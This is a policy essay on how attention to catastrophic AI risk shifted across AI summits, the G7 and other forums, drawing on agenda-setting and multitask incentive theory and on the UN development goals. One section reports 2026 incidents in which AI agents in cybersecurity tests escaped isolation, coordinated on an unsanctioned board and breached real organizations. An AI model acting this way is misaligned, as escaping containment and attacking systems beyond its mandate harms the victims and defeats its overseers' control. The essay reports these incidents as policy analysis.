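In July 2024, more than three months before the US election, Pouget (2024) reported in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of frontier systems. His main evidence was a report by the French government's AI commission, whose leader was also organizing the summit. The commission largely dismissed those risks as hype and suggested that governments were using them to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development to already dominant companies, most of them American.

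The commission applied this suspicion to a US rule that required American providers of computing power to tell their government when foreigners trained powerful models. It saw the rule as an attempt to slow foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier. The commission wanted more attention to concentrated power, disruption at work and the loss of languages and cultures. A French host who held these views would probably have moved the agenda away from frontier risk even if only 28 governments had attended.

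The turn may have begun earlier. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that France had itself proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, Mistral had raised €105m. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

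This is good circumstantial evidence of an industrial motive, but it doesn't establish that Mistral asked for a different summit or that French officials were insincere. Macron had promoted open AI development since at least 2018, five years before that funding round, and a country can sincerely fear American dominance while having a national champion to protect. Pouget thought France would have to convince others that its concerns were genuine.

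The dates rule out the Trump administration as the origin of the French change, and its influence doesn't explain the final Paris text very well either. If France had written the text to suit Washington, it would presumably have cut the language on diversity and sustainability that made the United States less likely to sign.

### A fixed membership: the G7

The G7 is a useful comparison because its treatment of AI changed a great deal even though the same seven countries belonged to it throughout, with the EU also taking part.

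| Year | AI summit | G7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bletchley: governments recognize the possibility of catastrophic harm | Under Japan, a code of conduct covers biological threats and self-replicating models |
| 2024 | Seoul: the leaders' text omits catastrophe, while ministers plan risk thresholds | Under Italy, texts discuss both risks and benefits |
| 2025 | Paris: the only use of "risk" concerns false or manipulated information | Under Canada, the leaders' AI statement never uses the word "safety" |
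| 2026 | New Delhi, in February: neither "risk" nor "safety" appears | Under France, in June, leaders pledge closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI |

Kraus traces the G7 texts up to 2025. The voluntary code of 2023 came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks about generative AI, and focused on reducing risk. Two years later the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, in which they promised to speed up adoption and find enough electricity. Their main concerns were the strain on power grids and people being left out of the technological revolution. The text no longer mentioned AI-assisted biological attacks.

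The word "safety" disappeared from the G7's main AI statement without any new members joining the group. This is strong evidence that wider participation was not the only cause of the summits' decline. Kraus finds similar changes in NATO's technology plans, at the Munich Security Conference and in domestic lawmaking. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and the US Congress considered blocking most state AI laws. Wider participation in the summits does not easily explain those decisions, even if the G7 copied the Paris summit, held four months earlier with many of the same governments.

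The American election explains the G7's change better than the change in Paris. G7 leaders speak jointly, so a statement without the United States would be a visible failure, whereas France could publish its summit declaration without an American signature. The timing also fits, since risk was still prominent in G7 texts in 2024 and had largely disappeared from them by the summer of 2025. According to a former Biden adviser whom Kraus cites, the G7 code had drawn heavily on promises companies made to the Biden White House. The Trump administration distrusted such codes, partly because some "AI safety" work also dealt with misinformation and diversity.

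Comparing the summits with the G7 can't isolate the effect of the host, because the G7 chair also rotates. Older G7 texts do suggest another reason for the decline. AI entered modern G7 declarations in 2016 as a subject for research funding, and the leaders' 2018 document on AI mostly described its promise and mentioned safety in passing. 2023 looks unusual by comparison. ChatGPT had just startled governments, prominent figures had called for a pause, and the head of OpenAI was warning Congress about extinction. A summit series that began then was likely to become calmer regardless of who attended.

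In June 2026, frontier AI returned to the G7 agenda at Evian. Trump was still president, and Macron, who had hosted the Paris summit, was the host again. Macron now said that regulation had "become imperative", according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. The technology and the access to it had changed. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that cybersecurity experts feared attackers would exploit Mythos, an Anthropic model built to find flaws in software, and that Trump had ordered Anthropic the week before to block foreigners from its advanced models.

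The G7 leaders at Evian were concerned with more than catastrophe. They asked officials to study the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and labour markets, and they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to the restricted American systems. Macron's commercial argument, reported in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, was that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could switch it off. Evian also does not prove that a small club does better than a broad summit. The New Delhi summit took place four months earlier, before these disputes, and three countries outside the G7, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, supported its *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), issued the same day.

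### Agents that reached real systems

Frontier risk became much more prominent in politics after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

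On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens by saying that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a defined capability threshold.

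Twenty-two leaders, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, endorsed the appeal to control frontier AI models. The first list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. This is some of the best evidence against the assumption that poorer or more varied partners will always neglect catastrophic risk. In return, the endorsers asked for countries in every region to have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). However, the endorsers were self-selected, and the countries the article lists do not include India, the most recent summit host.

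Within about a week of the appeal, the subject had come up in three other settings. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*. Two days later the White House announced a channel with China for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". China confirmed both but kept the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

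All this happened outside the AI summit series. The Security Council has 15 members, the dialogue has two and the accord involves one government. That pattern is consistent with breadth having been an obstacle, but timing could also explain it. No AI summit was due until June 2027, so governments with an urgent problem used the meetings they already had. Some of this took place at the United Nations, which is much broader than any AI summit. Secretary-General António Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats the week before the Security Council met.

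On 9 November Macron held a meeting that allows an unusually direct comparison with France's own summit. About 50 people took part, in person or online, including the leaders of Canada, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven companies. Under the agreement described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. Developers will provide ways to interrupt their systems and let qualified independent experts examine them. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

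Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot had said that France did not want to spend its time talking only about risks. Twenty-one months later, Macron wrote that the world had already seen how rapid progress in AI endangers collective security, in a post reproduced by NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the company pledges from Seoul and the Evian meeting among earlier work, but not the statement from France's own summit in 2025 or the New Delhi declaration.

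Macron was president for both texts, so a fixed French hostility to the subject can't account for both. Events most likely explain the difference, as Macron said. But he had also cut the meeting from over 1,000 people to about 50 and chosen safety as its subject, and the same comparison could support the view that large summits dilute attention to risk. French interests may also have changed, because the American restrictions at Evian had shown that a country without the leading models could lose access to them overnight.

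The July incidents also don't fully explain the change. Frontier AI was already back on the G7 agenda in June. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release, modelled on the organization that regulates American stockbrokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* traces that plan to the executives' pitch at Evian and to the US government's abrupt shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Escaped agents probably sped up a change that more capable models and American access controls had already started.

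By December, public statements had grown stronger, but few new obligations had followed. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After meeting Xi Jinping in China in November, Trump said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Trump also still opposes any "globalist regulation". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call gave no timetable or penalties. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for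 strict limits on the same day in early December.

### How much four summits can settle

With only four summits, nobody can calculate how much wider participation contributed to the change, as opposed to the different lead host at each summit or the change of American government. A chart of attendance against mentions of risk would appear to show a link, but so would a chart using almost anything else that rose between 2023 and 2026, such as the revenue of AI companies.

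A few well-chosen cases can still refute a claim that is too strong. The G7 in 2025 and the Seoul leaders' session show that a forum can drop catastrophic risk from its main text without growing, and the French preparations show that the Paris shift began before Trump's election. Breadth may still have had some effect. The search for signatures may well have kept the Paris and New Delhi texts vague, and dozens of governments did want to talk about access to AI. But French priorities explain the Paris shift better than breadth does. In New Delhi, India's priorities and its wide guest list point in the same direction, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

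Wider participation and the host's own priorities may not be separate causes, because a host decides how broad its summit will be. A senior Indian official told Brookings that opening the New Delhi summit to the public was a deliberate effort to democratize it. A host could also invite people because their interests suit its own. There is no evidence that India or France did so for that purpose, but the number of guests can't count as a separate cause when the host has chosen it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, say that the changes in summit names and the renaming of the British and American safety institutes each had "an independent cause". They don't demonstrate this, and the hosts, companies and governments involved influenced one another too much for the causes to be fully independent.

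No government has yet held a summit as broad as New Delhi's that put catastrophic risk first, and such a summit would be the most helpful evidence. Geneva could come close, although the Swiss announced their business-friendly theme after the July incidents. If dozens of governments sign a Geneva declaration that gives catastrophic risk a central place, it will be hard to argue that broad participation prevents this. If the declaration doesn't, broad participation and the host's business interests will again explain the result equally well.

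## How a longer list of goals thins attention and effort

Catastrophic risk can lose its place on an agenda even if no host dislikes the subject and no new member objects to it. New members may bring money and staff, but they don't add time to a two-day summit. People with several tasks also tend to favour the ones whose results they can show.

### How much fits on an agenda

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Each arena where people discuss public problems, such as a newspaper or a parliament, has a finite "carrying capacity", so problems compete for room in it. Attention in one arena can also spread to others (a news story may prompt a hearing, which prompts more stories), and this lets a problem grow quickly. But Hilgartner and Bosk argue that a problem needs sustained drama to keep growing, which is hard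 to maintain when a danger may produce no events for years.

They also rank problems by how much attention each gets. *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna's summary of this ranking. A few problems become celebrities, a larger group keeps some public attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain it, and most stay at the margins. Catastrophic AI risk was arguably a celebrity in 2023, slipped into the middle group, and became a celebrity again in 2026.

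Governments have the same difficulty. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that officials usually hear about far more problems than they can handle, so they mainly have to decide which ones can wait. Attention to one problem leaves less room on the agenda for others, and this "crowding effect" can rank problems without anyone intending it. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may lead to nothing in a busy one. In the valley with the old dam, a villager who reports a new crack will probably get a hearing at the next meeting if the committee has two subjects, but she may have to wait until it has discussed the phone mast if it has five.

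An institution can avoid some of this by dividing the work. Jones and Baumgartner note that specialists can deal with many issues at the same time, away from the front pages. The bottleneck comes when the whole institution has to decide something. Jonathan Lewallen (Policy & Politics, 2026) calls the move from handling many issues at once to making a decision the "serial shift". In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024), he asks whether narrowing the decision agenda to one set of conflicts might send attention to other issues. A longer list of subjects at a series of summits should therefore do less damage in the working groups than in the hour when the leaders meet.

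Agendas can grow long even when the people setting them are careful and act in good faith. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Baumgartner and Jones' newest book* describes a "paradox of search": policymakers who don't look for problems will miss some that need attention, but a thorough search will almost certainly find new ones, each of which might justify a new programme. Inviting more people is a way of searching, and newcomers to the AI summits raised real problems of access.

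Once a subject is on the list, it tends to stay there. In US budget and policy data, Jones and Baumgartner find that governments make large moves into new areas more often than large withdrawals from old ones. They suggest that the people affected can slow a cut more easily than they can stop an expansion. This is bad for a newly crowded agenda, since subjects are rarely removed to make room. It also gives some protection to an older priority that already has a budget, and may help explain why Britain's AI Security Institute kept most of its money after the summits had turned to other subjects.

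### When a smaller share is still a gain

When a coalition widens, its original priority can get a smaller share of the effort and still gain, because the total effort may be larger. The results for that priority equal its share of the effort, times the total effort, times the results per unit of effort. Suppose a narrow group spends all of its 100 units of effort on catastrophic risk and gets one unit of results from each. If it then widens and has 400 units, its results on catastrophic risk improve as long as more than a quarter of those units go to it and each unit still produces as much.

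| Coalition | Total effort | Share for catastrophic risk | Results per unit | Results for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| Broad | 400 | 20% | 1 | 80 |
| Broad, with a larger share | 400 | 25% | 1 | 100 |
| Broad, with more effective effort | 400 | 20% | 1.5 | 120 |

The original priority breaks even if it gets 25 per cent of the broad coalition's effort, which is the old total divided by the new one. If breadth makes each unit of effort 50 per cent more effective, because lawmakers listen more readily to a mixed group, the break-even share falls to about 17 per cent. With a 20 per cent share, the original priority then does better than it did when it was the group's only priority.

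The same calculation applies to each new member. Suppose the coalition has 400 units of effort and devotes 20 per cent, or 80 units, to catastrophic risk. A new partner then brings 100 units and devotes them all to jobs. Catastrophic risk's share falls to 16 per cent, but it still receives 80 units. That amount would fall only if the partner also persuaded the others to move some of it elsewhere.

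Unlike money, meeting time doesn't grow when new members join. If a summit used to give its whole main session to catastrophic risk and now gives it a fifth of the session, each remaining minute would have to achieve five times as much to make up the loss. A priority can therefore gain money and lose ministerial attention in the same year, and combining the two into one measure would hide both changes.

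The share is the easiest of the three quantities to observe, at least for money and programme time. It is also easy to misread, because a small share of a large package, like the British institute's, can look like a demotion even when its budget has shrunk only a little. Total effort is harder to observe because partners lend staff, count the same money twice or relabel existing work. The comparison also requires estimating how much the narrow group would have grown on its own. If it would have reached 150 units by now, the break-even share is 37.5 per cent instead of 25.

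Results per unit are the hardest to observe. Anyone can check whether a bill passed, but not how much safer it made the world. Leicht fears that a popular movement would lose its focus, and McCoy fears that a narrow group has no power. Both fears could be justified. If a law needs 300 units of pressure to pass, a narrow group with 100 achieves nothing, and neither does a broad coalition that puts only 80 toward it.

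### Why rewards pull effort towards measurable work

In the arithmetic, members choose each priority's share of attention and effort. In practice, that share depends on how staff spend their days, and staff may drift away from a priority that everyone still endorses.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin their account of such drift with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In their model, the opponents can be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

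Suppose a worker divides her time between two tasks for an employer. She finds an hour of either task equally tiring, and she likes the work enough to do 40 hours a week for a fixed wage. She doesn't mind how she splits those hours, so if the employer asks for 20 on each task, she does that.

The employer then offers a bonus for results on the first task, which he can measure. Extra hours now earn her more only if she spends them on that task, so she moves her time there until the second task gets none. She may also work longer than 40 hours. Because the employer sees only the measured output, he may well think the bonus is a great success. He could restore the balance with an equal bonus for the second task, but he can't measure it. If the whole job is worthless without that task, he should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder who renovates a house.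 The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether he is attentive to detail or gives good advice.

Most tasks displace each other only partly. In this more general case, ignoring measurement error, the right bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth 3 and an hour on the unmeasured task is worth 5. If the extra hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the bonus should be 3 minus 2.5, or 0.5. If it displaces 48 minutes, the bonus should be 3 minus 4, or -1, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful in itself.

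The conclusion reverses when the tasks help each other, so the number of goals matters less than whether they compete for the same hours. A bonus for teaching basic skills does no harm if pupils who read well are also easier to teach to think. Some of an AI coalition's goals might also help each other. A law requiring ordinary AI accidents to be reported, for example, could give members a win to celebrate and safety researchers a record of dangerous behaviour to use.

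Coalition staff seldom get bonuses, but they need to renew grants and impress members. A coalition's staff might work on both catastrophic risk and chatbots that harm children. Their main funder might worry more about catastrophe but renew the grant based on what they can show her. A children's bill that passes is easy to show. After a few renewals, the staff would learn to put their time into such bills, even though neither they nor the funder had changed their minds about which danger is greater.

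Holmstrom and Milgrom take their supporting evidence from business. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most a tenth of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. The model explains this difference in incentives, since a manager on commission might chase sales and neglect the long-term value of a restaurant someone else owns. The model fits this evidence well, but fast-food chains are very different from diplomatic summits, and the model assumes a single employer who knows what he wants.

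The two economists say that employer could instead give the most measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In a coalition, this would mean a separate team for catastrophic risk that doesn't have to compete with its colleagues on the number of bills passed.

### Measuring a catastrophe that doesn't happen

Preventing a rare catastrophe is an extreme case of a task whose results nobody can measure. Suppose safety work halves the annual chance of a catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if the work had no effect. A funder who starts out thinking that success and failure are equally likely, and then sees ten years without a catastrophe, should raise her estimate of success from 50 per cent to about 51. She would need more than 200 such years to reach 75 per cent.

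Failure would be easier to notice, but if the loss is irreversible, it comes too late for anyone to learn much from it. So funders and governments look at substitutes, such as the number of models tested or safety frameworks published. These counts are useful, but they measure activity rather than safety. A company can publish a framework with thresholds so high that no model will ever reach them. Once a grant depends on these counts, raising them becomes another task that can draw effort away from reducing risk.

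Near misses are a better guide than quiet years. After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators could count the agents that took part and read what they had written to one another. But the number of known near misses depends on how hard people look for them. A developer that monitors its agents closely will report more incidents than a careless one, so a funder or regulator that rewards low numbers may be rewarding developers for not looking.

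### What the Forest Service did with its new goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the multitask theory to the US government, where every agency has more than one goal. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and its officials want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure that they do and therefore judges them by results it can see.

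His main example is the Forest Service, which runs the national forests. The founding law of 1897 told their managers to protect water supplies and produce timber. Congress explicitly added wildlife, recreation and grazing in 1960, and firmer duties to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of species in 1976. The Service nevertheless kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. In 1991 congressional auditors found that the Service spent very little on wildlife and regularly failed to do the monitoring it had promised in its plans.

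Timber is easier to measure than scenic beauty, which is a matter of judgement, or wildlife, which hides. One researcher estimated in the mid-1980s that full information on yearly changes in a single major bird species in a single national forest could cost more than $1m a year. Officials' attitudes may have been an obstacle too. Biologists began to worry in the 1970s about what logging was doing to the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to find out. Biber cites an observer who thought its officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more", because knowledge could only get in the way of the logging. An agency that neglects a goal may also neglect to measure it, which makes the neglect harder to prove. Similarly, the statement from the Paris AI summit dropped the promise to monitor the companies' pledges.

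The Forest Service is a counterexample to the idea that new goals always crowd out old ones. Timber was one of its oldest goals, and mostly the newer goals suffered. The Service's staff were a major reason. In the 1950s more than 90 per cent of its professional employees were foresters, and it hired, trained and promoted people who shared its outlook. But age alone did not protect a goal. Water protection was as old as timber and much harder to measure, and in the 1920s the Service revised its view of what water protection required so that it could cut more trees in eastern Oregon and Washington.

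An AI coalition founded by safety researchers would have committed staff, as the Forest Service did, but no similarly easy way to measure its work. It might keep working on catastrophic risk for years after its official goals had multiplied, much as the foresters kept cutting trees, and then change its priorities as it hired people for the newer goals. The Forest Service paid more attention to the environment in the later 1980s and the 1990s, partly because its workforce had become more varied. The AI summits have no permanent staff, so they lack even this protection for their original goal.

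Biber is careful about what caused the Service's behaviour. The White House and members of Congress pressed for more timber, many members of the subcommittees that controlled the Service's funding came from timber districts, and part of its budget depended on timber sales. Some of this looks more like capture than drift. He also treats Congress as a single body with one set of instructions to keep the analysis manageable. A coalition has many members with different instructions, so his case shows how the mechanism could work there but gives little indication of how strong it would be.

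Famous disasters alone can't show whether having several goals makes regulators fail. The Cato Institute describes a book by Christopher Carrigan, *Structured to Fail*, about three regulators with conflicting duties, including Japan's nuclear safety agency, which had to both promote and oversee the nuclear industry. But if every American agency has several goals, so did the ones that avoided disaster, and a fair test would have to include them.

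### Whether one worry drives out another

Staff time is limited, but public concern may not be, since someone can start worrying about rogue AI and still worry about her job.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint from the other side of the AI debate, that talk of doom distracts people from the harm AI already does. In three online experiments, they compared how different portrayals of AI's risks affected the perceptions of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Concern about present harms remained high even after dramatic warnings. Participants consistently gave bias, misinformation and job losses priority over existential risk, Hoes wrote in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*,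 which gives the sample size as 10,800.

This is good evidence against a simple zero-sum view of public concern. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. It also notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against the people her result helped.

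Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. A widening AI risk coalition needs to know the reverse, whether talk of jobs and child safety reduces concern about catastrophe. The answer could differ because the study's participants already cared more about present harms, and people's top concerns may be harder to reduce than their lowest ones. Existential risk ranked at the bottom in Seismic's poll.

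In a newer study, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the Seismic Foundation, tested messages about AI and argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think extinction is a poor recruiting message because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. The researchers work in advocacy and have an interest in finding messages that mobilize people. If they are right, a coalition has a strong reason to talk about present harms. But even if a message raises concern about AI in general, concern about extinction might rise with it, stay flat or fall.

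Even a clear answer about public concern would tell us little about how an institution divides its budget. Survey participants can be very worried about five things at once, but a minister with one free hour has to choose between meetings. A closer test would ask participants to divide a fixed number of meeting hours among issues, include present harms in the options for half of them, and record how many hours each group gave to catastrophic risk. This would model a summit fairly well, but it would be a poor model of a coalition whose new members bring their own money, because the coalition's total resources would not be fixed.

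## From eight development goals to seventeen

Between 2000 and 2015, the United Nations had eight Millennium Development Goals, mostly about poverty, schooling and disease in poorer countries. In 2015 it adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which run until 2030 and apply to every country. Many more governments and campaigners helped write the second list than the first, and observers recorded the negotiations almost day by day. The change is therefore a good test of whether an agenda gets longer when more people write it, and whether its older priorities suffer.

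The first list originally had 18 targets and 48 indicators, the statistics used to track a country's progress. The second has 169 targets. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* lists 234 different indicators after the latest refinements, in March 2026, or 251 including repeats under different targets. Three of the original eight goals were about health: child deaths, maternal health, and HIV, malaria and other diseases. Health now has one goal of 17. If attention were divided equally among the goals, health's share would have fallen from 37.5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

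### A basement and a working group

World leaders met in New York in September 2000 and agreed the Millennium Declaration. It covered peace, disarmament, development, the environment, human rights, democracy and good governance, according to *Summary report, 13–14 July 2005* (2005) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks. A small group of officials wrote the short list of goals. Mark Malloch Brown, who then ran the UN Development Programme, said in The Guardian's *Mark Malloch-Brown* that they worked in the basement of the UN's New York office in "relative casualness" and nearly forgot the environment. He has recalled that the draft was already at the printers when he passed the head of the UN's environment programme in a corridor and hurriedly added a goal for it.

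The closed procedure produced a memorable list, but its contents depended on who happened to walk past the people writing it. The list also left out most of what the leaders had said about human rights and democracy.

The idea of replacing the goals came from Colombia, which was not one of the rich donors. In 2011 its foreign ministry began to promote a new set that would involve developed countries and give the environment much more weight. Governments took up the idea at the Rio+20 conference in 2012 but disagreed about who should draft the goals. A negotiator writing in Impakter recalls a deadlock between those who wanted the General Assembly to do it and those who preferred a high-level panel under the Secretary-General. The conference gave the job to a working group of the General Assembly. *Breaking the mold* (Chasek and Wagner, 2016) reports that the group's participants resolved not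 to repeat the closed process behind the first goals.

Rural 21's *The post-2015 Sustainable Development Goals* (2015) notes that 70 countries shared the Open Working Group's 30 seats. Six countries had a seat to themselves, and the others sat in pairs, trios and one group of four. In one of the odder groupings, Japan shared a seat with Iran and Nepal. Its delegate said at the end that the three did not coordinate their policies but did have "cooperation and friendship". Countries without a seat could also speak.

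The group met 13 times between March 2013 and July 2014. Governments held national consultations, experts gave presentations, and the UN webcast the formal meetings. The co-chairs, Macharia Kamau of Kenya and Csaba Kőrösi of Hungary, met campaigners in the mornings before the talks began. Governments still made the decisions, and at the last session Kamau asked civil society groups to respect "the sanctity of this room".

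### Why the list stayed long

In the mandate from Rio, governments asked the group for goals that were concise, easy to communicate and "limited in number", but they did not give a number. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–20 June 2014* (2014) and *Summary report, 14–19 July 2014* (2014) trace what happened to the drafts.

| Date in 2014 | Text | Goals or subjects | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
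| 21 February | First list of "focus areas" | 19 | – |
| 31 March to early April | Proposals from governments and other groups | – | Over 300 |
| 18 April | Working document | 16 | About 150 |
| 2 June | First full draft | 17 | 212 |
| 16 June | Co-chairs' shorter list | 15 | – |
| 19 July | Adopted proposal | 17 | 169 |

These figures went down as well as up. The co-chairs cut three subjects between February and April, and the final text has 43 fewer targets than the June draft. But the number of goals stayed well above eight.

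One reason is that the group spent its first eleven months listening. The co-chairs asked governments not to negotiate yet, and the group formally discussed more than 58 issues with the help of 80 experts. This was a sensible way to learn, but it also fits Jones and Baumgartner's warning that a thorough search for problems will find more of them. By the time anyone had to choose, every subject had been discussed and had gained supporters.

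By May 2014, governments generally agreed that the older subjects of poverty, food, education, health, gender and water should each be a goal. Those six filled places on the list before governments had settled anything about climate change, energy, cities, oceans or the rule of law, so these newer subjects could be added only by making the list longer or by sharing a goal with another subject.

Few supporters of a subject wanted it to share a goal with another. Several governments opposed merging sustainable consumption with another subject because it would "lose space". A delegate who wanted a separate goal for oceans pointed out that marine issues had received very little attention under the original eight goals because they were grouped with every other environmental problem. This is a good argument, and supporters of almost any other subject could make it too.

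The mandate called for balance between the economic, social and environmental sides of development, and delegates also counted goals to check for it. One delegate counted two economic goals, five or six social ones and four or five environmental ones. When others suggested merging the two economic goals, on growth and industrialization, developing countries refused because that would have left only one. Some rich countries thought balance meant giving every goal economic, social and environmental targets, but that gave nobody a reason to give up a goal.

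A shorter list had few determined defenders, partly because dropping a goal would help each remaining one very little. Suppose 17 goals share public attention equally, so each gets 5.9 per cent. If the group drops one, the other 16 rise to 6.25 per cent each. Their supporters gain about a third of a percentage point, which is too little to fight for, while supporters of the dropped goal lose their whole share and will fight to keep it. Many speakers conceded that a long list would lose the power to focus attention, but they could all believe this and still defend their own goal.

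The co-chairs tried to shorten the list on 16 June by handing out a version with 15 goals. It folded inequality into the poverty goal and, to judge from the objections, combined sustainable consumption with climate change. The proposal "did not immediately gain traction". Some opponents were defending the oldest priority on the list, ending poverty, and warned that adding inequality to that goal might dilute its focus. The shorter list would have kept much the same content under fewer headings, so it was not clear that poverty would gain from it.

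On the final morning, the co-chairs needed a text that nobody would block. Nigeria, Iran and several other countries objected to a target on sexual and reproductive health, while its supporters thought it too weak. The European Union said that if others reopened the text, it would want to do so too. Kamau called the proposal "a delicate balance that could very easily unravel". Japan complained that the goals were not "tweetable", and Cuba regretted the lack of goals on cultural diversity and population. After nearly three hours, the group adopted all 17 goals by acclamation and gave the co-chairs a standing ovation. Governments then had another year to negotiate the wider agenda, but the version they adopted in September 2015 still had 17 goals, with 169 targets.

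Negotiators found it easier to remove specific figures and obligations than whole subjects. A draft target on poor countries' exports had blanks for percentages. In the final version, governments are to "increase significantly" the exports of developing countries, with a number kept for the poorest of them. Negotiators also dropped a target on monitoring and reporting progress, which some delegates had called premature. At the end, South Korea complained that monitoring and accountability were missing.

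The number of indicators has grown much less, probably because the people revising them started from a specific number. A 2020 review added eight indicators and deleted six, leaving 231, according to Down To Earth's *Eight indicators added, six deleted* (2020). For the 2025 review, the statisticians aimed to keep the same number and allowed additions only in exceptional cases, as CICED's *IAEG-SDGs 2025 Comprehensive Review Process* explains. They did not want to add to the burden on national statistical offices. The total has risen by only three since 2020. "Keep the same number" is a much clearer instruction than "limited in number", though statisticians also have an easier task than diplomats, since losing an indicator embarrasses a government less than losing a goal.

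### The case for seventeen

The seventeen goals covered subjects missing from the original eight. The eight included no goal on inequality or governance, even though leaders had put good governance in the declaration on which they were based. Critics also saw the eight as imposed by donors, since a few officials wrote them and developing countries had to do nearly all the work. Under the seventeen, rich countries also have goals to meet, including on their own consumption. Germany, speaking also for France and Switzerland, told the working group that all three were ready to make changes at home.

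The procedure was fairer too. Timor-Leste, speaking also for Sierra Leone and Liberia, praised the "big voice" that small missions had, though none of the three countries held a seat. Kamau promised an annex listing what the co-chairs had removed from successive drafts and why. This comes close to Daniels's test of a fair process, and the officials in the basement did nothing like it.

Benin, speaking for the least developed countries, defended the number of goals because it allowed them to highlight the major challenges facing the world. This is a reasonable answer to Japan, because a short list, though easier to remember, may be of little use to the people whose problem it omits. A few months before governments adopted the goals, Evans and Steven (2015), in *What Happens Now*, were still asking the separate question of whether the longer list would get more done.

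### Progress under the first list

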